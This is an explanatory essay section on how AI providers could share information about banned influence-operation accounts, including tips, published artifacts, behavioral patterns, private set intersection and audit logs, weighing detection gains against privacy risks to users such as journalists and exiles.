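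### How much detection a provider would lose by sharing less

Providers have a good reason to share some information about the operators they ban. An operator who loses a ChatGPT account can open one with a competitor the same afternoon, and OpenAI has found that some operators use several AI models at different stages of their work. If five companies each needed ten weeks to find the same operator, the operator could get 50 weeks of service by moving from one to the next. With a prompt and accurate tip from the first company, the other four might act within days. These figures are invented, but the problem seems to be real. In the A2Z case, an operation that OpenAI had banned had links to one using Claude.

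Sharing tips has limited benefit because a tip can't stop an operator from running an open model on their own machines, as some Chinese operators do. Sharing mostly inconveniences operators who prefer the leading commercial models, though there seem to be plenty of them.

Companies can get much of this benefit without exchanging users' identities, by sending each other material that an operation has already published. In February, OpenAI described a pro-Russian operation aimed at African readers, in which a user had asked ChatGPT to alter an image apparently made with Google's Gemini. The image became the banner of a Facebook Page about Kenya. OpenAI could give Google only that banner, and Google could search for the account that had produced it. This method doesn't work against some operators, because they edit the output or never publish it where anyone can find it.

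Sharing patterns of behavior would catch more of those operators, but it is less private than it looks. A tip with an email address leads to one account, whereas a pattern that fits one in 10,000 of a company's 100 million accounts requires staff to examine 10,000, most belonging to people nobody suspected. If the pattern includes VPNs and foreign phone numbers, many of those accounts will belong to exiles and journalists. A pattern is a good alternative only when genuine users rarely show it, as with reusing an unusual block of instructions word for word.

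Sometimes a company needs to know whether it shares a customer with another company. Private set intersection, a family of cryptographic protocols, lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. In one version, company A has a secret number *a* and company B has a secret number *b*. They convert each identifier *x* into a mathematical object *H(x)* that is easy to raise to a power but practically impossible to convert back into *x*.

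1. A sends B the value *H(x)ᵃ* for each banned account.
2. B raises each value to the power *b*, which gives *H(x)ᵃᵇ*.
3. B sends A the value *H(y)ᵇ* for each of its customers, in random order.
4. A raises these to the power *a*, which gives *H(y)ᵃᵇ*, and compares them with the values from B.

If *x* and *y* are the same phone number, the results are identical. Otherwise they look random, and neither company can test guesses on its own because it lacks the other's secret. In this version, A learns how many numbers match, and the companies can arrange the last steps so that B learns which of its customers matched.

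The protocol prevents outsiders and honest partners from carrying out the 100-second laptop attack. A dishonest partner could still add every mobile number in Iran to its customer list and see which ones matched, so the companies would need to limit list sizes and have an auditor check that the entries are real customers. The protocol also doesn't protect people who match by mistake. If A wrongly bans a reporter, the match exposes them to B just as an ordinary email would.

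This method finds only exact matches, so it misses an operator who uses a new email address and phone number with each provider but flags an honest freelancer who uses the same address everywhere. Provider B should therefore respond to a match by reviewing what the customer did on B's own service, and should never close the account automatically.

Expiry dates on shared signals help patient operators most. Meta's discovery of about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts suggests that some suppliers prepare accounts long before using them, and an operator could wait for a one-year signal to lapse. But waiting would delay the operator by a year, and a company that still had good evidence could renew the signal after rechecking it.

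Keeping audit logs would barely reduce a company's ability to detect coordinated accounts. A log of which employee opened a signal, when and for what case would make it easier to catch someone like Abouammo, as long as a person outside the investigations team reads it. It would not prevent a first lookup. The log also records who is under suspicion, so the company should replace suspects' names with internal case numbers and delete old entries on a schedule.
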